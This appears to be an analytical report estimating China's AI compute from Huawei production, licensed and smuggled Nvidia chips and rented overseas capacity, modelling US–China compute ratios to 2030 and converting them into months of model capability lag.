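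The parts supported a rapid rise in Huawei's output. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, most of them 910Bs, which use one die each. That is around 200,000 H100 equivalents. In 2025 the total was about 550,000 H100 equivalents, and 653,000 of the chips were 910Cs.

Production in both years would have used about 2.5 million dies, allowing for packaging losses, so TSMC's dies alone could have been enough. SMIC was also making dies, and Patel and colleagues expected it to produce enough in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. That was far more than Huawei had memory for, so dies were accumulating while its memory stock shrank.

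Epoch AI tracks how much memory remained. It assumes that Huawei received 80 per cent of the stockpile and subtracts what went into chips in late 2024 and 2025, including failed packages:

| | Millions of gigabytes |
|---|---|
| Huawei's share of the stockpile | 166 |
| Used for 300,000 910Bs | 24 |
| Used for 610,000 910Cs | 98 |
| Left at the start of 2026 | 45 |

The remainder is enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. Huawei also used smuggled memory in 2025, which left enough of the stockpile for another 150,000. Epoch AI adds these to get its estimate of 430,000 910Cs for 2026, or about 330,000 H100e. This part of Huawei's output will be the hardest to repeat.

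Huawei's stockpiles of TSMC dies and foreign memory should both run out by the end of 2026. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues estimated that the dies would last nine months at most, and Epoch AI estimates that the memory will run out in 2026. Both calculations rely on estimated purchases and output, so Huawei could have more left. Once the memory is gone, Huawei will depend on Chinese and smuggled supplies.

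A stockpile of parts adds computing power slowly, because the parts must first be made into chips. A million H100e of finished chips would have equalled a fifth of the American stock at the end of 2024. Huawei needed two years to turn the parts into chips, and meanwhile the American stock grew about eightfold. The 330,000 H100e from the last of the memory would have equalled 7 per cent of the American stock when Huawei acquired the memory, but will equal less than 1 per cent at the end of 2026. The delay did have one advantage, because the stockpile kept Huawei's production going until CXMT could begin making HBM.

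### Licensed H200s in 2026

The January 2026 policy was a large concession. The H200's processing performance is almost ten times the usual export limit, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) explains that Chinese buyers had to adopt procedures to comply with the export rules. The chips also had to undergo independent testing in the United States, so they travelled from TSMC in Taiwan to China through America, where the government collected a 25 per cent tariff.

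Actual sales were much smaller than the cap of about 890,000 H200 equivalents, which Washington had tied to US sales. Chinese buyers spent $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October. The newer B300 costs about $40,000 and an H200 should cost less, so that money would buy at least 60,000 H200s. If Nvidia charged the same price per H100 equivalent as it does for the B300, $16,000, the money would buy 150,000 H100 equivalents. By either estimate, China received about as much compute as the United States adds in one or two days.

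AsiaOne's figures fit this range. It reports that Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in recent months. If all ten buyers received that many, the total would be 100,000.

AsiaOne also cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s are in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing has not approved large-scale imports. At $16,000 each, they would cost $9.6 billion, four times Nvidia's licensed sales for the quarter. That gap could mean that Nvidia recorded the revenue in other quarters or has not recorded it yet, or that the count is too high.

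If the chips are in Hong Kong, Nvidia's decision to stop shipping does not affect them. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the chips have presumably already cleared the American licensing process. Beijing could release them at any time. That would add 600,000 H100e, which is more than all of China's legal purchases up to April 2025 and equals about nine days of American additions.

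Nvidia announced the halt on 17 November, and its sales forecast for the next quarter includes no licensed chips for China. The halt may not last. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the H200 sales, was not running the company when it did so. Its board reinstated him later that month after hearing from senior US officials, according to *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (Pensalwar, 2026). It is too early to know what Chinese buyers will use instead.

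### Smuggled chips and memory

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have brought into China, and published estimates have very wide ranges. For 2024, ChinaTalk uses a CNAS estimate of 140,000 chips, with a 90 per cent interval from 17,500 to 780,000. Most were probably H100s and H200s, so each counts as about one H100e.

ChinaTalk ran its own simulation of the compute smuggled in 2025, drawing 200,000 random combinations from a range of values for each uncertain input. The median total was 312,000 H100e, with an interval from 176,000 to 565,000. Smuggling probably increased that year because the halt in H20 sales left buyers short and because each of Nvidia's newer chips provides more compute.

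The simulation is sensitive to individual cases. Its median was 240,000 until news of an alleged plot to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China raised it by 30 per cent, and another case could do the same. The interval for both years together is probably too wide, because ChinaTalk added the two years' lower limits to get 193,500 and their upper limits to get 1,345,000. The total would reach either limit only if both years were at the same extreme.

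Pensalwar puts the restricted Nvidia chips now in Chinese hands at $10 billion. At $16,000 per H100e, that would be about 625,000 H100e. This is more than ChinaTalk's median of 452,000 but well within its interval, and Pensalwar's figure comes a year later.

Smuggled memory is a smaller and even less certain supply. Epoch AI's estimates imply that it was enough for about 115,000 H100e of Huawei chips in 2025 and 40,000 in 2026. Epoch AI infers the quantity of memory from unusual revenue at two distributors and an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte, and calls the result highly speculative.

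Smuggling recurs, so it is a flow in the model, but an unreliable one because it changes with enforcement. By ChinaTalk's median estimate, smuggled chips equalled about 3 per cent of the computing capacity the United States added in 2025. To keep that share in 2026, smugglers would have had to bring in about 780,000 H100e. Smuggled chips may also be less useful than legal ones, since Nvidia does not service them and it is unclear how well other engineers can repair large clusters.

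### How much compute China rents

ChinaTalk's median estimate for remote access is about one million H100e, more than it attributes to any other source. ChinaTalk gave each known or reported cluster a range of possible sizes, then multiplied the sum to allow for unreported clusters. Southeast Asia contributes the most. The largest uncertainty is the size of a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves ByteDance and the American cloud company Oracle.

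*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives bounds of 670,000 and nine million H100e. The upper bound is the compute left over after subtracting what American AI developers rent. It isn't a serious estimate, because Chinese customers would have to be using almost everything else. If the reports of Chinese rentals are accurate, the true figure is probably around 670,000. ChinaTalk also starts from these reports, which may be why the two estimates are fairly close.

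Another widely repeated figure is that China's remote access will grow from one million H100e in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. It comes from an Institute for Progress study, which the South China Morning Post reported and ServerNews then picked up. ChinaTalk's 2.8 million is a different figure, which covers all of China's compute, owned and rented, about two years earlier.

The Institute for Progress expects China's total compute to rise from 4.6 million H100e in 2026 to 8.8 million in 2027, so rentals would supply over 40 per cent of the increase. Rentals would also grow slightly faster than the American stock in the middle case, so they were the one foreign supply on course to keep pace with American growth. In the model they would act like a proportional quota, whose effect on the ratio does not fade.

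The forecast dates from October 2026 and assumes substantial further access to American-designed chips. In the forecast, these chips supply about 65 per cent of China's compute in 2027, or 5.7 million H100e. If all the rented chips are American designs, the remaining 2.9 million H100e would be in China itself. China had about 900,000 H100e of American chips at the end of 2025, so another two million would have to arrive in two years, under licence or by smuggling. That looks doubtful with H200 shipments halted.

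The figure for 2026 is easier to support. The Institute for Progress puts China's own stock at 3.6 million H100e, excluding the rented million. ChinaTalk's 1.8 million for the end of 2025, plus a year of Chinese production, the H200 sales and another year of smuggling at the 2025 rate, comes to about 3.3 million. Including the H200s in Hong Kong would raise that total to 3.9 million.

Rented chips are often newer than the ones China can buy. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use them for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. This argument is not very convincing, because most of the traffic in a training run stays inside the data centre. China's restrictions on sending user data abroad seem a more likely obstacle.

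### The rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could legally rent Nvidia chips overseas, and the Chinese model Kimi K3 had drawn attention to the practice. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a US agency was working out how the companies did this. The resulting rule took effect on 19 November. It is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on chip exports, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

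The rule regulates chips, not the rental contracts themselves. According to Morrison Foerster, an exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or with an ultimate parent there. The requirement also covers a later change of use, so an operator that imported chips for other customers may need a licence before offering them to a Chinese one.

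"Significant" means more than 12 million points of total processing performance, the same measure McGuire uses. An H100 scores 15,832 (1,979 trillion operations a second multiplied by eight bits), so the limit is about 760 H100e, a small fraction of the computing needed to train a leading model. The limit applies to the total across data centres that work together as one system, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting a large cluster across connected buildings.

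The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer or user is an American company that qualifies for an exemption. It gives chip factories and packaging companies fewer ways to treat advanced chips from unapproved designers as exempt from the controls, which should make it harder to repeat Huawei's purchase from TSMC.

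Data centres that were already providing significant computing to Chinese companies on 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions". This threat is serious for a cloud company that needs new chips every year, but weaker for one that is content with the chips it has. Some commercial recommender systems, which choose the posts and products that users see, are exempt. The law firm Morrison Foerster considers the agency's claims about the legality of earlier rentals contestable, and the agency is taking public comments until 19 January. How much of the rented million will disappear, and when, is still uncertain.

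### What remains after a ban

In the model, an infusion of chips that China owns shrinks only at the retirement rate. At 0.15 a year, about three-quarters of it is left after two years. A rented infusion stays at full size during the contract, and the cloud company may replace old chips with newer ones, but it falls to zero when the contract ends.

Rented chips also complicate the comparison of stocks. A chip that Oracle owns and ByteDance uses is part of the American stock if chips are counted by owner, but part of the Chinese stock if they are counted by user. When the rental ends, Oracle can rent the chip to other customers, including American ones.

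If China lost all its rented computing at the end of 2026, its compute would fall by 22 per cent, from 4.6 million H100e to 3.6 million. With an American stock of 40 million, the ratio of American to Chinese compute would rise from 8.7 to 11. A ban on chip sales could not have such an immediate effect, because it stops only new purchases.

In earlier years Chinese companies could turn to another foreign supply when one closed, but this may be harder now. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, notes that in November Washington and the American AI companies acted at the same time against rented chips, smuggled chips and Chinese developers training on the outputs of American models. The H200s in Hong Kong could replace about 60 per cent of the rented compute if Beijing released them. Otherwise the main alternative is Huawei, which would need about two years to replace a million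 H100e at the 500,000 a year that Chinese memory supports in 2026.

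## Run the scenarios: how far the gap narrows and when it reopens

Chinese buyers received only about 100,000 licensed H200s in the quarter to October 2026, whereas a year earlier American analysts had been preparing for millions. Deliveries in the millions are still possible. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, Rhodium Group considers both a deal with China and strict enforcement of the controls, and expects an outcome between the two.

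### Two forecasts of large exports

McGuire assumed that Nvidia would export three million H200s to China in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027. An H200 counts as one H100e, so the 2026 exports would total three million H100e. He concluded that China would acquire more compute in 2026 than it could make in any year until 2028 or 2029. The production estimates above broadly support him. In the middle case, China makes 2.2 million H100e in 2028 and 4.1 million in 2029.

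McGuire also put the exports at about 9 per cent of the compute Nvidia would produce in 2026 and 3 per cent in 2027, even though the second delivery is 50 per cent larger than the first. These percentages imply that Nvidia's output would rise from about 33 million H100e to about 150 million in one year, whereas Epoch AI's figures suggest 23 million and 48 million. Part of the difference comes from the unit, because total processing performance gives extra weight to fast four-bit arithmetic, which makes a B300 worth 3.8 H100s instead of 2.5.

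The other forecast, the Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), compares only the compute each country would get from chips made in 2026. Hopper is the Nvidia generation that includes the H100 and H200. With no exports and no smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much compute as China. With unlimited H200 exports, it would get 1.2 to 6.7 times as much.

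The range from 21 to 49 depends on the numerical precision developers use. Blackwell chips are three times as fast on four-bit numbers as on eight-bit ones, while the H200 cannot calculate in four bits. The Institute for Progress assumes that 70 per cent of American production could benefit. Tripling that 70 per cent makes the American total 2.4 times as large, which accounts for almost the whole range.

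The range with exports also depends on Chinese demand. The American advantage falls to between 1.3 and 4.0 if developers use eight-bit calculations, and to between 2.1 and 6.7 if they use four-bit ones. (The study's summary gives 1.2 where its detailed results give 1.3.) In every scenario with exports, Beijing contributes up to $15 billion in subsidies and China also smuggles in some Blackwells. Chinese companies spend as much on H200s as they would have on a Blackwell chip made for the Chinese market, but get only 70 per cent as much compute. In some scenarios, making H200s for China also reduces the supply of chips for American buyers.

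### A yearly ratio near one is not parity

Reaching the near-parity ratio of 1.3 would take an enormous delivery of chips. The United States added about 25 million H100e in 2026, while Chinese designers made about 1.1 million, including chips with foreign memory. The ratio without exports was therefore about 23, close to the 21 that the Institute for Progress had forecast. To bring it down to 1.3, China would have needed another 18 million H200s, or about ten million if every one had come out of American supply. Demand was probably much smaller. Carnegie Endowment (2025) cites an Institute for Progress estimate that China would buy more than two million chips in a year without restrictions, and Phillips-Robins and Tan report orders for more than two million H200s.

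Adding 18 million H100e to China's stock would not have closed the gap. China would have finished 2026 with 22.7 million H100e, including rented chips, and the United States with 40 million, or 1.8 times as many. The American total includes 15 million from earlier years, which a comparison of one year's production leaves out. To match it, China would have needed an additional 35 million H100e, more than the world's output in 2026.

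The three-million case shows how quickly a yearly ratio can change. Nvidia's output in 2026 is about 26 times Huawei's (23 million against 880,000). Adding three million H200s to China's side reduces the ratio to 5.9, or to 5.2 if those chips are also subtracted from Nvidia's total. If China receives no more H200s after that and Huawei has only Chinese HBM, the ratio rises to about 100 in 2027 and stays there in 2028. Including the Huawei chips that don't need HBM would put the ratio between 50 and 60 in both years.

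Very little of that jump reflects a change in how much compute Chinese developers can use. The three million H200s would still be running in 2027 but would no longer count as new.

### Adding the infusion to China's stock

The same delivery has a smaller and smoother effect on the ratio of stocks. The calculation starts at the end of 2026, when the United States has 40 million H100e and China has 4.6 million, including one million that it rents, for a ratio of 8.7. A delivery of three million on the last day of the year would raise China's total to 7.6 million and lower the ratio to 5.3.

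After that, both sides follow the middle cases from the earlier estimates. American additions grow 2.1-fold a year from 25 million H100e. China's own production grows 1.9-fold a year from 600,000 H100e, the amount that Chinese memory can support. Rented compute stays at one million H100e. Each side retires the chips it owns at a rate of 0.15, which leaves 86 per cent of them after a year. China receives no other foreign chips or memory.

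The next table applies these assumptions to infusions of different sizes. The smallest equals the H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong, and the second smallest equals one estimate of the cap on licensed sales.

| Infusion, millions of H100e | Ratio on delivery | Ratio at end of 2027 | Months until the ratio is back at 8.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 7.7 | 15 | 2 |
| 0.89 | 7.3 | 14 | 3 |
| 2 | 6.1 | 12 | 6 |
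| 3 | 5.3 | 11 | 8 |
| 18 | 1.8 | 4 | 23 |

Carnegie Endowment's argument that the size of the sale is decisive, with several million chips mattering far more than a few hundred thousand, holds for the first year or so. A delivery of 600,000 is hard to distinguish from the uncertainty in China's stock, while three million would be an obvious change. Size has less effect on when the gap reopens. Selling 18 million chips instead of three million would delay the return to the old ratio by only another 15 months.

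An earlier delivery would have narrowed the gap more. If McGuire's three million had arrived at the start of 2026, they would have cut the ratio from 5.4 to 2.6, because the American stock was then only 15 million. But the United States added so much during 2026 that the ratio would have returned to 5.4 in a little over eleven months.

### Five policies to 2030

The table below compares five policies. In the single-infusion case, China receives three million H100e at the end of 2026 and nothing more. The fixed quota adds another three million every later year. The proportional quota gives China 12 per cent of American additions, which is also three million in 2026 but grows with the American buildout. In the last case, China loses all its rented compute at the end of 2026 and receives no infusion.

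Each cell gives the compute ratio and, in brackets, the compute lag in years. The lags are based on the estimated path of the American stock (5 million at the end of 2024, 15 million a year later) rather than a single growth rate, because American growth has been slowing. The narrowing is half gone when the ratio has risen to 7.0, halfway from 5.3 to 8.7.

| End of year | No infusion | Single infusion | Fixed quota | Proportional quota | Rented compute lost |
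|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8.7 (2.1) | 5.3 (1.6) | 5.3 (1.6) | 5.3 (1.6) | 11 (2.3) |
| 2027 | 17 (3.0) | 11 (2.6) | 8.0 (2.3) | 6.2 (2.1) | 21 (3.1) |
| 2028 | 27 (3.7) | 20 (3.5) | 13 (3.0) | 6.7 (2.4) | 32 (3.9) |
| 2029 | 39 (4.4) | 32 (4.2) | 20 (3.7) | 7.0 (2.6) | 43 (4.5) |
| 2030 | 49 (4.9) | 45 (4.8) | 29 (4.4) | 7.2 (2.6) | 53 (5.0) |
| Half the narrowing gone | | May 2027 | September 2027 | December 2029 | |

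In the column without an infusion, the ratio of the US stock to China's rises from 8.7 to 49. China built up most of its present stock with foreign chips, parts and data centres, and in this scenario those supplies stop growing or end. The United States would then add 46 times as much compute as China in 2027 and 62 times as much in 2030, so the ratio of the stocks moves towards those figures.

That is a harsh assumption, since Chinese buyers have so far replaced each supply they lost. Continued smuggling alone, at about 300,000 H100e a year, would lower the 2030 ratio only from 49 to 47. A new legal supply or a large new rental market would matter more, and either would work like one of the quotas.

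A single infusion lowers the ratio for a few months, but by early September 2027 it is back at 8.7. China is still better off, because without the infusion the ratio would be well above 8.7 by then. The improvement in China's relative position, compared with no infusion, halves by the end of September. The infusion shortens the compute lag by five months on delivery, three months at the end of 2028 and one month at the end of 2030.

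The return to 8.7 marks when the gap will again be as wide as it is today, but measuring the sale's effect requires comparing the columns with and without the infusion. When the gap would be widening even without the sale, it always returns to 8.7 before that effect has disappeared.

The fixed quota helps China more than it did in the earlier example with equal growth. Three million H100e a year exceeds China's own annual production until 2029, so the quota cuts the 2030 ratio from 49 to 29. But the ratio passes 8.7 in the spring of 2028 and keeps rising, because the yearly delivery stays the same while American purchases grow.

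Only the proportional quota comes close to holding the gap steady. The ratio of American to Chinese compute still drifts up because the quota supplies China with only 12 per cent of what America adds, while China's stock just after the first delivery equals 19 per cent of America's. Even if China's own production became negligible, the ratio would never exceed 8.3, or one divided by 0.12. But this quota requires far more exports than the other scenarios. By the end of 2030, China would have received about 109 million H100e, compared with 15 million under the fixed quota and three million from the single infusion.

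Losing rented compute has the opposite effect of an infusion. The loss of one million H100e matters less as the American stock grows, and half of its effect is gone after about eleven months. By 2030 the ratio is 53, compared with 49 without the loss. This assumes that rentals would have stayed at one million H100e. If they would have grown as fast as the American stock, losing them would be like ending a proportional quota, and the damage would not fade.

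### What it would take to hold the ratio

To keep the ratio at 5.3, China would have to add about 19 per cent as much compute as the United States does each year. The table gives the amounts in millions of H100e.

| Year | Additions needed | China's own production, middle case | Imports or rentals needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10 | 1.1 | 9 |
| 2028 | 21 | 2.2 | 19 |
| 2029 | 44 | 4.1 | 40 |
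| 2030 | 92 | 7.8 | 84 |

The additions needed in 2030 nearly equal what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce for the whole world in 2028. China's production grows sevenfold between 2027 and 2030 but still supplies less than a tenth of the total. Even if Huawei produced 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, Epoch AI's optimistic range, it would supply at most a fifth.

By the same arithmetic, American proposals that set a minimum ratio may stop exports only temporarily. Moolenaar's 10 per cent limit, as Phillips-Robins and Tan describe it, would cut off exports whenever the ratio fell below ten. The ratio is now 8.7 with rented chips included, so sales would stop. Without imports, the ratio would pass ten early in 2027, and sales could resume. Exporters could then sell up to 3.5 million H100e in 2027 without breaching the limit, 8.7 million in 2028, 19 million in 2029 and 41 million in 2030.

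Phillips-Robins and Tan present this rule as stricter than their own target of 8 or 9 to 1, and it is. But if American growth continues and China's own supply stays small, either rule would allow more chips in 2027 than McGuire's three million. Even a ratio that looks strict today would allow many sales when the gap would otherwise widen fivefold. Officials would not have to approve every sale the ratio allowed, and a limit on chip quality could still block many of them.

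### Which assumption matters most

The next table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the three-million infusion. The low and high values for American and Chinese growth come from the earlier estimates.

| Assumption changed | Months until the ratio is back at 8.7 | Ratio in 2030 with the infusion | Ratio in 2030 without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 45 | 49 |
| Low American growth | 13 | 11 | 12 |
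| High American growth | 7 | 81 | 89 |
| Low Chinese growth | 8 | 84 | 102 |
| High Chinese growth | 8 | 27 | 28 |
| Retirement rate of 0.10 | 8 | 43 | 48 |
| Retirement rate of 0.25 | 8 | 47 | 51 |

American growth matters most. Varying it moves the 2030 ratio between 11 and 81, and it is the only one of the three factors that noticeably changes how long the gap narrows. Chinese growth has a large effect by 2030 but almost none in the first eight months, because China's factories add so little compute in 2027 in every case. The retirement rate hardly affects the 2030 ratio or how long the gap narrows.

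The infusion affects the 2030 ratio less than any plausible change in either side's growth. If American growth is low, for example, the infusion lowers the ratio only from 12 to 11.

China does best when American growth is low and Chinese growth is high. After the infusion, the ratio rises from 5.3 to nearly 10 at the end of 2028, then drops to 6.2 by the end of 2030 and keeps falling. The infusion makes little difference by then, since the 2030 ratio would be 6.6 without it. China would be catching up because its factories were expanding quickly while American companies had stopped increasing their spending.

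China's starting stock is also uncertain. ChinaTalk's interval for the end of 2025 runs from one million H100e below its median to two million above. Shifting the stock at the end of 2026 by the same amounts gives starting ratios from 11 down to 6.1, which an infusion of three million H100e would lower to between 6.1 and 4.2. A smaller starting stock means a wider gap but a larger proportional gain from the same infusion.

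Smuggling is a large part of this uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with an interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Its median is about 50% higher than ChinaTalk's. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, December 2026) says that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. An eight-chip H200 server uses at most 10.2 kilowatts, according to the Institute for Progress, so 1.5 gigawatts could run about 1.2 million H200s. If the chips were all B300s, they would provide about two million H100e. Both figures would be lower if the 1.5 gigawatts includes cooling and other equipment.

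A larger hidden stock would mean the United States' present lead is smaller than it seems, but it would have little effect on the forecast, because hidden chips age and lose relative importance just as an infusion does. In the scenario with the infusion, two million more hidden H100e at the end of 2026 would lower the 2030 ratio from 45 to 42.

IFP argues that H200s made for China use scarce factory capacity that would otherwise almost certainly go to chips for American customers, and that the first 250,000 probably displaced such chips. If all three million had displaced an equal amount of American compute, the United States would have finished 2026 with 37 million H100e, and the ratio would have been 4.9 instead of 5.3. The effect of a single year's displacement on the ratio would fade along with that of the infusion, but the effect of a lasting reduction in American growth would not.

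### Errors that make an infusion look permanent

An infusion of compute can look enormous or trivial depending on which country's yearly additions it is compared with. Three million H100e equals five years of Chinese production at the 2026 rate, counting only chips with Chinese memory, but about six weeks of American additions. Neither comparison gives the ratio between the two countries' total stocks. The infusion cuts Nvidia's lead over Huawei in one year's output by more than three-quarters (from 26 to 5.9), but it cuts the American lead in accumulated compute by about 40 per cent. Reporting the first figure as the change in "the compute gap" almost doubles the apparent effect.

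Chip counts exaggerate the effect even more. If three million H200s were added to Huawei's 2026 output, there would be 5.9 million Nvidia chips against 4.5 million on China's side, a ratio of only 1.3, but the ratio in compute would be 5.9. Chip counts also understate the US lead in existing stocks. CSIS expected the United States to have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, a threefold lead, and noted that the lead in compute would be larger. Based on ChinaTalk's estimate of the compute China owned at that date, the compute lead was about eightfold. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips but only 10 per cent of the world's AI compute.

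Treating the leader's compute as fixed is a harder mistake to notice, because the figure was often correct when an analyst first used it. McGuire calculated that if four Chinese companies shared three million H200s equally, each could build a data centre nearly three times as powerful as the largest then operating, SpaceX's Colossus, which had the equivalent of about 275,000 H200s. He added that larger American sites were under construction. Less than a year later, Colossus 2 had about 1.1 million H100e, so each Chinese data centre would be about two-thirds as powerful as the largest American one.

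Epoch AI estimates that even if Nvidia's output stopped growing in 2028, it would still be about seven times an optimistic projection of Huawei's output in 2030. Without that condition, the sevenfold lead would look like a forecast that China will have closed most of the gap. If Nvidia's output kept growing 2.1-fold a year, its lead in 2030 would be between 25-fold and 37-fold.

Projections can also be too high when they start from output that relied on a stockpile. Huawei's output rose about 1.6-fold in 2026, to 880,000 H100e, but about 370,000 of that used foreign memory, most of it from a stockpile that is now running out. Chinese memory supports only 500,000 H100e. Two more years of growth at the same rate would bring output to about 2.3 million H100e in 2028 if it started from 880,000, but only 1.3 million if it started from 500,000.

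The correction can go too far, as it did when SemiAnalysis predicted that Huawei's output would fall in 2026. Epoch AI leaves smuggled memory out of its baseline for Huawei, although it considers smuggling a likely recurring source that may be hard to expand.

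## Convert the compute gap into months of capability lag

An extra three million H100e would shorten China's compute lag by about five months on delivery. It would probably shorten the capability lag by less, because capability depends on more than compute. In mid-2026 the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by about five months, while China's compute trailed by roughly two years.

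### The measured lag

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) merges scores from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. A gap in points therefore converts into months:

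lag in months = 12 × (gap in points) / 14

Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored 157.3 on its release in July 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led at the time with 162.5, so the gap was 5.2 points, or 4.4 months.

Another method is to look up when an American model first reached the Chinese model's score. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro passed Kimi K3's score of 157.3 on 5 March, also 4.4 months before Kimi K3 was released. The two methods rarely agree so closely. The table shows the results of both for five Chinese releases, using Epoch AI's scores.

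| Chinese model | Release in 2026 | Score | Points behind best US model | Months, at 14 points a year | Months since a US model reached that score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January | 148.2 | 6.9 | 5.9 | 5.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 7 April | 150.9 | 7.7 | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 April | 149.2 | 12.5 | 10.7 | 8.5 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 19 May | 153.6 | 8.2 | 7.0 | 5.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | 157.3 | 5.2 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

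The two methods give different lags because American scores rise in jumps. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro the day before DeepSeek released V4 Pro, which added 2.7 months to DeepSeek's lag when measured by points but nothing when measured by dates. The same discrepancy appears for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Since January 2026 they have trailed closed models by an average of 8 points and four months, according to Epoch AI, but at the usual rate scores take nearly seven months to rise 8 points. Dates fit the definition of capability lag better, so the five-month estimate relies mainly on them.

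The estimate is still rough, because Kimi K3's 90 per cent interval runs from 154.7 to 159.7 points, which corresponds to a lag of three to seven months. The lag also grows between Chinese releases. The day before Kimi K3 came out, China's best model was Qwen3.7-Max, and the lag had reached seven months. In an earlier Epoch AI analysis, which used scores up to December 2025, the lag since 2023 also averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14.

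The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran its own benchmarks on DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put the model about eight months behind the frontier, close to the 8.5 months in the table. According to CFR, DeepSeek acknowledged a lag of three to six months in its technical paper and compared V4 with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Of those three, only Opus 4.5 has an ECI score close to V4 Pro's. The eight-month estimate also fits DeepSeek better than China as a whole, because four days earlier Moonshot had released Kimi K2.6, which scored higher and was about five months behind the Americans.

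Most other measures also show China gaining ground in 2026. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 ranked third on an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. On LiveBench, another collection of tests, the American lead fell from 15 per cent early in the year to 9 per cent in May and 3 per cent after DeepSeek's September release, according to Bloomberg Intelligence figures reported in 观察者网's *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026). But we can't convert that 3 per cent into months without knowing how fast LiveBench scores rise, and scores bunch together as models near the top of a test.

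The American frontier then jumped again. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, about six points above the trend. Kimi K3 would trail it by 14 months if the gap in points is converted to time, but by only eight months if the gap is measured by dates. Neither figure is a fair measure of China's position in November, because DeepSeek and Alibaba have released newer models since Kimi K3.

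### Why a 25-fold production gap goes with a lag of months

If the leader's output grows 2.5-fold a year, Nvidia's roughly 25-fold lead over Huawei in yearly output corresponds to a lag of three and a half years. The 8.7-fold ratio of the two countries' compute stocks corresponds to about two years, still much longer than five months.

Part of the explanation is that the training run for a finished model uses only a small share of a country's chips. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5 took 66 trillion trillion operations and Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, took 500 trillion trillion, though it calls both figures speculative. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking took about 4 trillion trillion. If each chip achieves a fifth of its rated eight-bit speed, a 100-day run would need about 1,200 H100s for Kimi K2 Thinking, 19,000 for GPT-5 and 150,000 for Grok 4. Even the Grok 4 run would have used only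 about 5 per cent of the 2.8 million H100e available to Chinese developers at the end of 2025.

Those chips have to work together, so the number that one developer controls matters. CSIS argues that national totals are the wrong measure and that China needs only enough concentrated compute for one laboratory to keep up. In theory, Huawei's Horinger site could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in six months, while Colossus 2 could do it in two weeks. CSIS expects a single leading model to need millions of chips by 2030, when concentration would no longer make up for a small national stock.

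Chinese developers can also devote a larger share of their compute to research. If they used only a quarter of it to serve users, compared with about half at OpenAI, the 8.7-fold gap in total compute would become a 5.8-fold gap in compute for research and training. Releasing open weights may help them do this, because foreign companies can then run the models on their own machines.

Rented chips narrow the gap further for some companies. Parekh, citing The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*, says that data centres outside China provided the vast majority of Moonshot's access to Nvidia chips and were vital to training Kimi K3. Kimi K3 has the shortest lag in the table, but it is therefore weak evidence of what a developer could do with Huawei's output alone. Moonshot has since dropped a planned $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips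 in Indonesia. *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026) reports that Alibaba has warned that the November rule could affect its data centre plans abroad.

Following someone else probably saves the most compute, because the leader spends much of its own on experiments that fail, and a follower can skip many of them once it knows what worked. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, four months after OpenAI's first two, and it scored higher than both. Developers can also use distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Three US agencies allege that six Chinese developers have extracted billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from American models since late 2024. Caixin Global (2026) reports that the agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement".

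### What an infusion does to the lag

A simple formula gives a rough conversion. Suppose a share c of the frontier's progress comes from growing compute and the rest from better methods. If both countries have the same methods, the one with less compute trails by

capability lag = c × compute lag

Two Chinese models hint at the size of c. R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking used almost the same training compute, but Kimi K2 Thinking came out ten months later and scored 5.7 points higher. That is a gain of about seven points a year with little change in training compute, or half the frontier's usual gain. If methods account for half of progress, c is one half, and a two-year compute lag would produce a capability lag of about a year.

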